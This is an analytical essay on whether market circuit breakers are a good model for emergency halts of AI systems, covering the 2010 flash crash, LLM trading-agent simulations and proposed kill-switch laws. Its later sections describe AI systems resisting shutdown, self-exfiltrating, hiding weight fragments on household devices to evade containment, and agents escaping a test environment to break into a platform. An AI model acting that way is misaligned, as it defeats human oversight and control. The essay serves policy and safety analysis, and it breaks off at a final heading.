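# Where the market circuit-breaker analogy breaks down for AI emergencies

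## How a market halt works, and what an AI halt would stop

In finance, a circuit breaker is a rule that an exchange sets in advance to stop trading when prices move past a fixed limit. US stock exchanges adopted their first one after "Black Monday" in October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by more than a fifth in a day. As Vereckey recounts in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, regulators wanted to give investors time to pause and gather information so that they would not trade in a panic. Most other large markets have since adopted similar rules.

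Some researchers and legislators now want a comparable emergency halt for artificial intelligence. The attraction is easy to see. AI systems increasingly act without a person approving each step, as trading programs have done for decades, and they can do a lot before anyone has understood what is going on. But a market halt works because of certain facts about markets, and an AI halt could mean anything from ending one conversation to switching off a building. (AI researchers also use "circuit breaker" for a technique that trains a model to break off harmful answers, which has nothing to do with exchanges.)

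### The crash of 6 May 2010

A flash crash is a very fast fall in prices that mostly reverses within minutes and is driven largely by automated trading. The best-known one took place in the United States on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated it together and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

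Traders were already nervous that day, mainly about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a future whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and selling it is a quick way to insure a portfolio of shares against a fall. The investor left the selling to a program, which was told to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. The instruction set no minimum price and no minimum time for the sale.

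That created a feedback loop. The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long. They soon tried to sell what they had bought, and passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, according to the CFTC and SEC, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Most other buyers had left, and the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

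How much blame the one big order deserves is disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, replied that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the order was running. Those figures support CME's case less than they seem to, because much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, and an order's effect on the price depends on how many people are still willing to buy.

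At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused trading in the futures market for five seconds. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, described the trigger: the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts, and the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell jumped from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points. The gap stayed that wide for less than a millisecond. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise, although the big sell program kept selling until about 2:51. The return of buyers was enough to stop the fall, even though nobody had found or removed its cause.

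Shares took longer. *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010), testimony by the head of the SEC, reports that the Dow was down 3.9 per cent at 2:42 and 9.16 per cent at 2:47, then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and closed 3.2 per cent down. Some individual stocks fell much further. Procter & Gamble lost about 36 per cent before recovering, and one stock that opened and closed above $40 traded at a penny in between. The fall in the Dow was too small to trigger the circuit breaker for the whole stock market.

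The New York Stock Exchange had its own brake for single stocks, which switched a fast-moving stock from automatic trading to a slower, manual auction. Other exchanges had no such brake, and orders went to them instead. CME Group, in its account of the day, put Procter & Gamble's low at 2:47:15 and the one-cent trades in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:47:54, when the futures were already rising. CME had an interest in blaming the stock exchanges. Schapiro was more careful. She said some people thought the New York brake had driven buyers away and others thought it had drawn them in, and two weeks after the crash the SEC had not decided which was right. It was clear, though, that orders could go around a stopped venue.

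After the close, exchange officials agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60 per cent or more away from the last price before 2:40. This cancelled more than 20,000 trades in 326 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share. The cutoff was rough, and someone who had sold at 55 per cent below the earlier price did not get the shares back.

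### The US rules today

The SEC's guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, describes two mechanisms. Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 per cent | All trading stops for 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13 per cent | The same |
| 20 per cent, at any time of day | All trading stops until the next trading day |

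The other mechanism was created in response to the 2010 crash and applies to single stocks. It forbids trades outside a band around the stock's average price over the last five minutes. For most stocks, the band extends 5, 10 or 20 per cent above and below that average. If the price stays at either edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

### What a market halt relies on

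These rules depend on six features of the stock market that their designers could more or less take for granted.

Trading has a chokepoint, meaning a place that an activity must pass through, so whoever controls it can stop the activity. For shares, the chokepoint is the set of venues where people trade them, which a regulator supervises. The New York exchange's brake of 2010 shows why a halt must cover all the venues, since trading halted at only one moves to the others. Today's market-wide halts cover every stock exchange at once, and the options exchanges stop too. When some exchanges won permission to trade through the night, the SEC approved price bands for the new hours as well, which are due to start on 6 December 2026 (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). The bands apply to every venue open at night.

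A market halt begins when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent, which anyone can check without having to make a judgement. On 9 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the index fell that far at 9:34:13 a.m., and the market began to reopen exactly 15 minutes later, according to a New York Stock Exchange filing in the Federal Register (2021). The halt can begin before anyone knows why the market fell. This is useful because the cause may take time to find. Two weeks after the 2010 crash, the SEC was still working through six hypotheses. But the rule depends on the index, and a task force that reviewed the March 2020 halts recommended a backup in case the index ever becomes unavailable.

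Prices also tend to recover, at least when they fell because of a shortage of buyers rather than bad news. This is why a five-second pause could help so much in 2010. But on the four days in March 2020 when the market-wide halt was triggered, the S&P 500 still closed between 5.2 and 12 per cent down, because the bad news was real.

A trading halt does little harm, because a company like Procter & Gamble keeps operating while its shares are not trading. But investors cannot sell during a halt. Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, argues that a halt forces people to keep their holdings while news comes in that they would like to act on, and that this is a real risk when nobody knows what the holdings are worth. Investors tolerate halts partly because they are rare. The market-wide halt stopped US trading five times between 1988 and the end of March 2020.

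Exchanges can cancel a trade the same evening, because it is an entry in records that they and their clearing houses keep. This power has limits, and people who sold at 55 per cent below the earlier price did not have their trades cancelled. Still, it means a halt may come a few minutes late without much lasting harm.

Finally, the 2010 pause never had to hold against someone determined to keep selling through it, because nobody in the market profits by evading a halt. The high-frequency firms wanted to make money, and they waited when trading stopped. Schapiro told the Senate that the SEC had found no evidence of hacking or terrorism, though she could not yet rule them out. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake sell orders that day, but even he needed a working exchange, since a manipulator of prices earns money only by trading at them.

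### Models, weights and agents

Whether AI has these features depends on which part of AI is being considered. An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a large file of numbers, called weights. The developer produces the weights through training, which involves feeding huge amounts of text and practice tasks through thousands of chips, usually for weeks or months, and adjusting the numbers along the way. To run the model, someone loads the finished file onto chips, which compute answers. This takes far less hardware than training.

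Anyone who has the weights file and enough hardware can run the model without asking or even telling the developer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. Others keep the weights on servers they own or rent and sell access to the model. Their customers send in text and get text back, but never receive the weights.

Stopping a training run delays or prevents a future model, but it does not stop finished models already in use, and an emergency will usually involve those. The line between training and use is a little blurred, because developers now train models partly by letting them act on practice tasks, and a model that acts can do damage during training.

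An agent is an AI model that someone has set up to take actions through tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment system. If a chatbot gives bad advice, a person still has to act on it, but when an agent makes a bad payment, the money has already gone.

### Three kinds of emergency

"AI emergency" can mean at least three things.

One case is a runaway interaction on a provider's own servers. For example, several thousand agents buying and selling for different firms might all run on the same provider's machines. The buyers' agents order more of a component because its price is rising, and the sellers' agents raise the price because orders are coming in. This is an accidental loss of control, since nobody intended the harmful interaction, and it closely resembles the loop between the sell program and the high-frequency traders in 2010. The provider can stop all the agents in one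 place, and none of them will try to carry on. If the market analogy holds anywhere, it should hold here. Even so, there is no equivalent of the S&P 500 for judging when a halt is needed, and some of the ordered goods may already be on lorries.

A model is copied-out if at least one working copy runs, or could run, on hardware its developer does not control. A thief may have taken the weights, an employee may have leaked them, or the model itself, running as an agent with access to the weights file, may have sent a copy elsewhere. Every open-weight model is copied-out from the day of its release. That is not an emergency in itself, but it could become one if the model later turned out to be capable of something dangerous. In all these cases, the other copies can keep running even if the developer switches off all its own servers.

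The remaining kind is an attack already under way, in which the model may never have left the provider's machines. Suppose an agent has broken into a company's network, because a criminal told it to or because it made a mistake during another task, and the provider notices and stops it within the hour. By then the agent may have left lasting effects that stopping it does not undo, such as stolen data, passwords that still work, and software it has installed on the company's computers. Stopping the agent achieves containment, meaning that the agent does nothing further. Containment alone was enough for the futures exchange in 2010, but an attack like this may also need neutralisation, which means removing the cause of an incident so that the halt can end safely. Neutralisation takes more work, since somebody has to find the software and change the passwords.

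The three can overlap. A copied-out model can carry out an attack, and a runaway interaction can leave lasting effects. A copied-out model or an attack may also involve an adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against attempts to stop it. A human attacker may do the same on the system's behalf, and the market rules have no provision for either kind of resistance.

### What a halt can stop

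An exchange can stop only trading, in one stock or in all of them. AI could be halted at several levels, which differ in who can act and what else would shut down.

| Level | Who can stop it | What else stops | What goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run (a single task or conversation) | The provider, or the customer who started it | Almost nothing | Every other run, including the next one by the same customer |
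| One account | The provider | That customer's other work | Other accounts, including any that the same person opened under another name |
| A whole service | The provider | All customers' use of the model | Copies outside the provider's control, and other providers' models |
| A data centre | Its operator, or a government that can give the operator orders | Everything else that runs in the building | Copies in other data centres |
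| Chips | Anyone with a technical means of disabling them | Possibly all work on the chips in question, whoever owns them | Chips that the mechanism does not cover |

The upper three rows are service halts, in which a provider stops a model from running or cuts off some or all of its users. The lower two are compute halts ("compute" means computing power), which stop chips, clusters of chips or whole data centres, whatever model they are running.

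Halts further down the table generally reach more, do more collateral damage and involve more people. A provider can end a run or close an account within minutes on its own authority, because it controls the software that serves the model. A data centre operator may not know which models its tenants are running, so it would have to take someone's word that there is an emergency, or shut down a lot of unrelated work.

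The right level of halt depends on the emergency. Halting the service would stop the runaway purchasing agents, and halting a few hundred accounts might be enough. The upper three levels in the table would not stop a stolen copy running on a stranger's hardware, and the lower two would help only if somebody knows where the hardware is or can reach the chips remotely. No level in the table covers passwords that a thief already has.

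## The case for emergency halts of AI services

Emergency halts make the most sense for runaway interactions. Agents that react to each other within seconds can go through hundreds of rounds before a person has read the first alert. A rule set in advance can trigger a halt in time because people made the decision earlier, when they had time to think. The halt only has to interrupt the loop, whatever the cause, as the five-second trading pause did in 2010.

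The case for emergency halts requires only that some AI emergencies be accidents that happen too fast for people to respond. Supporters can accept that a halt might not stop a stolen model or a determined attacker.

### Graduated halts in a market for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests what such a rule could look like. It starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, will first appear in a group of specialised agents rather than a single model. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and together they produce a financial report that none of them could have written alone. Such a group may also do harm that nobody could have predicted from its members individually. The paper therefore proposes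 that agents deal with each other inside a controlled market, connected to the open internet and real financial systems only through monitored gateways.

Software in this market would track several warning signs: a rapid rise in how often agents transact, one group of agents taking an unusual share of the resources, agents creating new tools at an unusual rate, and general volatility. The system would respond in steps. At the low end, it would make each transaction more expensive, or put a rate limit (a cap on requests per minute) on particular fast-moving agents or on one part of the market. At the high end, it would pause all non-essential agent activity. Related emergency controls would quarantine individual agents or switch off risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

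A US stock exchange reopens after 15 minutes whether or not anyone understands why prices fell. In the DeepMind proposal, a halt automatically triggers an analysis, and full operation resumes only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. That seems right for agents, because the 2010 pause could work only if buyers came back, whereas agents that return with the same instructions may well do the same thing again.

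Halting an agent is also harder than halting a trade, because the agent may have handed parts of its task to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues want the system to track everything an agent has delegated, so that a halt stops those parts too. They also want a safe way to resume after a false alarm. They accept that software may need the authority to stop agents by itself, because human overseers would be too slow.

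The market halt depended on a chokepoint, and this proposal would create one by requiring every agent to have a registered identity traceable to a legal owner and to act through gateways that somebody controls. But the researchers say they are writing about a large future network, not today's agents, and an agent that already buys from ordinary websites is outside any such market. They also list the warning signs but don't specify the level at which any of them would trigger a halt.

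### Accidents that end on disconnection

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives the clearest reason to think that disconnecting the agents would be enough. He sorts catastrophic incidents by whether anything is working against the response. For adversarial incidents, he wants measures that escalate step by step and stay in place until somebody has verified that the threat is gone. Accidental incidents arise from coupling, meaning how directly and how fast one system's output becomes another's input. He argues that these incidents stop once responders break the coupling, because no participant was trying to keep them going.

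This holds for what Gruetzemacher calls a cascade event, a fast feedback loop among AI systems that he compares to a flash crash. It holds less well for the rest of his accidental category, which includes "slow capture", where a society relies on AI for years until people have lost the skills to manage without it. Disconnecting the systems at that point would reveal the dependence but not fix it. So the argument for automatic halts covers only the fast accidents. Even after those, Gruetzemacher expects some neutralisation to be necessary, though it might be as simple as disabling the mechanism through which the agents coordinated. He also suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis.

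He expects automatic halts to be relatively easy to adopt politically because other industries already live with them. Exchanges halt trading, electricity grids disconnect when their frequency strays too far from normal, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. Preparing for an adversarial system, by comparison, would take authority at the level of national security. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that automatic halts are the politically easier of the two options. Even stock exchanges adopted theirs only after the crash of 1987.

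Gruetzemacher also insists that systems should end up disconnected if the halting mechanism itself fails or is compromised. Train brakes work the same way, clamping down when they lose the air pressure that holds them open. If AI systems kept running by default, a fault in the safeguard could leave agents operating at full speed while everyone believed it was in place. The drawback of disconnecting by default is that every such fault causes an outage. That is probably bearable for one company or data centre, where he would place automated kill switches and limits on how fast AI systems may take decisions, but it is not bearable for a national power grid. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, such as widespread shutdowns of power and production, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. He makes an exception for cases where people have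 already lost the ability to order a shutdown themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose 200 manufacturers each have a purchasing agent that buys the same pressure sensor, which normally costs $10, and the suppliers have agents that set the price. The buyers' agents check the price every minute. If it has risen, they treat the rise as a sign of a coming shortage and order 20 per cent more than the minute before. When orders rise, the suppliers' agents raise the price by 10 per cent.

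In the first minute, each buyer orders 100 sensors at $10 each. In the second, it orders 120 at $11 each, which raises its spending from $1,000 to $1,320. Spending keeps growing by 32 per cent a minute. None of the agents has malfunctioned, and a human buyer who feared a shortage might do much the same, but over weeks.

With a spending limit, the payment software blocks any order that would take an agent's spending on one component above $10,000 in an hour. After five minutes, each of the 200 buying agents has spent about $9,400. A sixth order would cost each agent another $4,000, so the software blocks it and alerts a person at each firm. Without new orders, the suppliers' agents have no reason to raise the price again, so the loop ends. Each firm has bought about 744 sensors and paid roughly $2,000 more than they would have cost at $10. Without the limit, each firm would have spent about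 $84,000 by the end of the twelfth minute.

Lifting the limit alone would restart the loop, so someone then has to find out whether there really is a shortage. If there is not, the firms can remove the instruction that makes the agents buy more when the price rises, and let them continue. If a supplier's factory has burned down, the higher price was partly justified, and firms that urgently need sensors should be allowed to buy them.

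Purchasing agents have no equivalent of the S&P 500, but a spending limit doesn't need one because it relies on a number that software can check. The limit is also outside the model, so an agent cannot use persuasion to get past it. It blocks only spending, so the agents can keep comparing suppliers or answering emails. This makes the halt narrower than ending even a single run.

A spending limit on each agent won't stop a loop among 2,000 agents if each spends $9,000 and stays under the limit. Somebody who can see all the orders has to limit the total. A provider could do this if it ran all the agents, but if five providers ran them, each would see only its own share of the orders.

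### Stops that sell and stops that wait

One objection is that crude automatic stops can make a cascade worse. A stop-loss order, for example, sells a holding once its price falls to a set level. Each sale lowers the price, which triggers more stop-loss orders.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested this with AI agents. They first measured how three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, would trade a holding of 300 shares. They ran each model on 108 market situations, three times each. Half of the situations included a made-up, unsourced report that the company was under investigation for its accounting. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the report appeared, Luna sold 77 per cent of the time, and the sales covered all or nearly all of the shares. The models differed more when only the price had moved. Luna never traded on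 price alone, while DeepSeek often sold after large falls if it was already losing money.

The researchers then put up to 800 agents, whose decisions followed these proportions, into a simulated market. For an hour, the agents could trade one stock worth a constant $100, and other traders bought it whenever its price fell below $100. Each agent decided every four minutes. The researchers applied one of three shocks: the fake report, a moderate sell program, or a larger one that by itself produced a 9.2 per cent fall like that of 2010.

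The fake report caused a fall of at least 5 per cent in every run with 400 agents, but moved the price by 0.1 per cent when there were none. In the 2010-sized crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. No agent had malfunctioned or come under an attacker's control. They all sold everything within the same four minutes, faster than the other traders could buy.

The study then tested two automatic stops, each applied by software outside the model once an agent had lost 3 per cent. One barred the agent from trading, and the other, a stop-loss, sold its shares. The stop-loss turned 400 of 450 shocks into price falls of more than half (there were fifty runs for each combination of three models and three kinds of shock). When agents were only barred from trading, the 2010-sized crash stayed at 9.2 per cent, the same as without agents. The objection is therefore right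 about automatic stops that take an action such as selling. A stop that makes an agent wait adds nothing to the cascade, and Wang and Saxena recommend that limits work that way once many agents trade the same stock.

Another test used a market-wide freeze, which blocked new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without waiting for any model to answer. With the freeze alone, the average deepest fall after the fake report shrank from about 9.6 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The rule's speed matters because one published trading system took more than four minutes to reach a decision when timed, so it could not have served as its own safeguard. Faster models would not help either, since DeepSeek agents deepened the 2010-sized crash to 35.9 per cent when they decided every minute instead of every four.

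After the fake report, the single-stock pause now in force in the United States failed to trigger in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The rule compares a stock's price with its average over the last five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. Agents therefore got past a threshold that regulators had designed for other traders, even in financial markets, the one field where the circuit-breaker analogy is almost literal.

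A more sensitive rule raises more false alarms. In an hour with no shock, the ten-minute freeze halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because the Gemini agents' own purchases moved the price. A looser threshold reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5. All of these rates are far higher than the rate of market-wide halts on the real stock market.

It is unclear how far these results apply to other agents. The simulated market included traders who knew what the stock was worth and always bought below that price, so prices were bound to recover. Orders for sensors have no comparable corrective mechanism. The results also depended on timing. When each agent acted at its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13 per cent of runs after the fake report, although 600 crashed it in 97 per cent. The difference between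 a stop that sells and a stop that waits should be more robust than these percentages, because it depends only on whether the stop itself reinforces the feedback loop.

### What legislators have proposed

Bills on AI shutdown multiplied in the second half of 2026, after agents built on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, has the most detailed published text. It would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company behind a system must also offer it to others, for instance as an online service, and, together with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year. The Department of Homeland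 Security could revise these definitions every year.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would have to consider gentler measures too: slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

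The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a halt after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million;
- a system hides a capability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms;
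- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower because it requires that an incident has already happened, although three of the four kinds of incident do not require that anyone was hurt. It also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". It is debatable whether that exclusion would cover agents that escape from a test, as happened in July.

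A company that receives an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and records, and notify users where it can. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

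These triggers don't fit the best argument for halts well. The purchasing agents in the example did what their owners had told them and hid nothing, so only the clause on deaths and damage could apply. Together, the 200 firms overpaid by about $400,000, which is 0.4% of $100 million. The bill is mostly about a model that resists, deceives or acts on its own, and a halt in those cases is least like a market pause.

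Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States, but companies would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a committee to study the risks first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. His objection blocked fast-track passage but did not defeat the bill. It counts a little against Gruetzemacher's forecast of low political cost, because even a switch controlled by the companies raised worries about disruption.

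Two other federal proposals would cover more than AI services. The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have been working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

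That last provision matters to California, where most of the leading US developers are based. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly and fully. He returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law but did not require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) adds that officials also had to consider placing independent auditors inside AI companies and making companies report losses of control. Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November and promoted a kill switch for dangerous releases, as LAist's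 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. The recommendations are not binding on companies unless the state turns them into law.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply, and has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. A proposed amendment in the United Kingdom concerns data centres, so it belongs with halts of compute rather than of AI services.

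| Measure | Who decides on a halt | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Fast-track attempt failed on 16 September 2026 |
| Frontier Act | The commerce secretary | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| California's recommendations | A future law would have to settle this | Published on 18 November 2026 |
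| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | In force |

The US bills will lapse if they have not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

Neither the three federal bills in the table nor the European power triggers a halt automatically. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would first have to establish that an incident had occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The loop in the sensor example would have ended long before then. An official's order suits an emergency that lasts for days, such as a model that keeps behaving dangerously after release.

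Financial law is ahead of AI law on automatic limits. As Wang and Saxena point out, US brokers with direct access to the market must already block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and firms that trade by algorithm in the EU must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow the department to write automatic slowdowns into its rules, but would not require it to. Until a legislature requires automatic limits on agents, they depend on the companies that run the agents.

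## The case that a halt cannot reach the harm

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, has worried for years that these weapons could start a "flash war", similar to the 2010 "flash crash" in which trading programs helped drive down stock prices. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. If both sides field them, the weapons may react to each other faster than any officer can follow, and a skirmish may grow into a war that nobody chose.

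Scharre argues that armies cannot copy the market's trading halts. In *Army of None* (2018), a Carnegie Council talk about his book of the same name, he mentioned the market's circuit breakers and added, "There is no referee to call time-out in war." He drew the same contrast in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, the think tank where he works. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he still knew of no good way to call a timeout.

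He worries more about attacks on computer networks, which can unfold in milliseconds, than about fighting with physical weapons. Ships and missiles take time to move, so people can usually begin to react, and in the 2018 talk he called a flash war between physical weapons "probably not that plausible". Many AI emergencies would also happen on computer networks, and his argument is strongest for those.

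### Why it takes a referee

An exchange halts all traders at once, so none of them loses an advantage by waiting. Hostile states have no authority above them that can impose such a halt, so one of them would have to stop first.

The 2015 Defense One essay *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* gives an example. Country A breaks into country B's networks to steal information. B's defences automatically trace the intrusion and attack A's systems, A's defences strike back, and the exchange spreads to new networks. Officials in B could ease the conflict by switching off their counterattacks, but A might then exploit the opening. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

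The same essay describes a loop that could have been stopped without a referee. In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price a textbook on insect genetics. One program charged 1.27059 times the other's price, and the other charged 0.9983 times the first one's. Each round raised the price by about 27 per cent, until it passed $23.6 million. Either bookseller could have ended this by switching off its program, and would have lost nothing by going first. Scharre's argument applies when stopping first puts a party at a disadvantage, as it does between rival states.

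The argument also applies to criminals, who have no reason to respect a pause. A provider can close a criminal's account, but the criminal may move to another provider or run a private copy of a model. If a government ordered every provider to pause, companies that use AI to defend their networks would lose access to it, while criminals with private copies would still have theirs. Scharre sees a similar imbalance even without a halt. He told 80,000 Hours that attackers may be more willing than defenders to release AI software whose behaviour they cannot predict.

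### Could a treaty supply one?

Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton accept that combat has no central authority, but they think states could create a substitute. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, they propose a treaty that would put a circuit breaker into all military AI. The breaker would depend on an "escalation metric", which might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, autonomous weapons and the AI systems that advise commanders would pause or scale back offensive action on both sides. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

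The three authors concede that an aggressor could keep its operations below the trigger and still achieve its aims. They would make the metric sensitive to subtler aggression and let defenders respond in proportion. They also accept that defenders might lose some ground during a pause meant to keep a skirmish from becoming a war.

A harder problem is checking that the other side has installed the breaker at all. The paper cites the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent, but that body's inspectors can visit a factory, whereas a breaker is software inside a weapon. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that other countries can count a state's missile silos, but no state will let a rival examine the software that runs its nuclear forces. A country that secretly removed its breaker could go on attacking while its opponent's weapons were paused.

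Some agreements hold without inspection. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Scharre argues that the United States would follow this rule anyway because it thinks automating a launch is unwise. But few governments would pause their own weapons in the middle of an attack unless they were confident that the other side was pausing too.

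### What a US-China channel changes

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The closest model in Scharre's work is the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for encounters between the two countries' forces. Scharre wants a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It would be meant for peacetime disputes, in which neither side wants a war. That is his reply to the objection he expects from critics, that nobody would follow the rules in wartime.

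His 2018 talk gives an example of this. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and the United States protested. China blamed an unauthorised decision by someone junior and returned the drone. Whether or not that explanation was true, it gave both governments a way to end the dispute.

An AI channel could do the same if, say, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network. Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack and explain how the company was stopping it. That might keep an accident from looking like an act of war. Either government could also ask the other to act against criminals on its territory.

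However, a channel does not let either government switch off the other's systems, and it helps little if one of them ordered the attack. Officials also need time to reach each other and check what they hear, and a fast intrusion may be over by then. Scharre told the Harvard International Review, for *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, that the test of any such arrangement is whether states adhere to it.

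### When the opponent is the AI

In Scharre's examples, a person or a state usually wants the attack to continue. Gruetzemacher considers adversarial loss of control, in which the opponent is the AI system itself. He argues that a circuit breaker is the wrong tool in that case because it is built to reset quickly, and an opponent can use the pause to prepare.

He proposes a ladder of measures instead, borrowing the idea from nuclear strategy. The first steps are to monitor more closely and isolate particular systems. Next, governments could cut networks and deny the system computing power. At the top they would shut down electricity and production, which he expects would disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Each step needs approval from a higher level than the one before, and ends only after verification. As a rough rule, a measure is justified only when the incident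 threatens at least as much damage as the measure would cause.

How far up the ladder a response has to go depends on how capable the system is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. Gruetzemacher gives each combination a name:

| | Not yet embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | "Nuisance rogue": it resists shutdown but is not hard to contain | "Swarm": many simple agents copy themselves across cloud servers and household devices |
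| **Highly capable** | "Self-exfiltration window": it has just escaped and still depends on computers that people can identify | "Rogue AI": it has prepared for attempts to contain it and may control money or physical assets |

A service halt might be enough for the nuisance, but the swarm has no single switch.

The distinction between containment and neutralisation matters most with an opponent like this. If a government cuts the network connections of every data centre where a hostile system is running, the damage stops and the system is contained, but its weights are still on the machines. If the government reconnects the data centres a week later, the system can start again with nearly the same power to do harm. Gruetzemacher describes this as resetting the clock. The opponent may even be better off, because it has seen how the authorities respond.

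Neutralising a rogue AI could be very difficult. He imagines a system that has hidden pieces of its weights on household devices, along with a program that reassembles them once it detects signs in the news that restrictions are easing. He concedes such a system might run extremely slowly. He also discusses a proposal by Vermeer, a researcher at the think tank RAND, for an AI that hunts down the rogue one, but notes the hunter would probably need to be just as unconstrained. The surest method is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. He doubts governments would do either, since a hidden system would stay quiet and the pressure to restore services would be strong.

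All of this is reasoning about hypothetical systems, not evidence from past incidents, but defenders have faced opponents who adapt to containment before. Scharre gives the example of Conficker, a widespread internet worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer). A task force of companies and government agencies fought several versions of it, all written by humans. In October 2025, Scharre thought AI models were not yet good enough at programming to change themselves in this way, though he expected them to improve.

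### What would set off the halt

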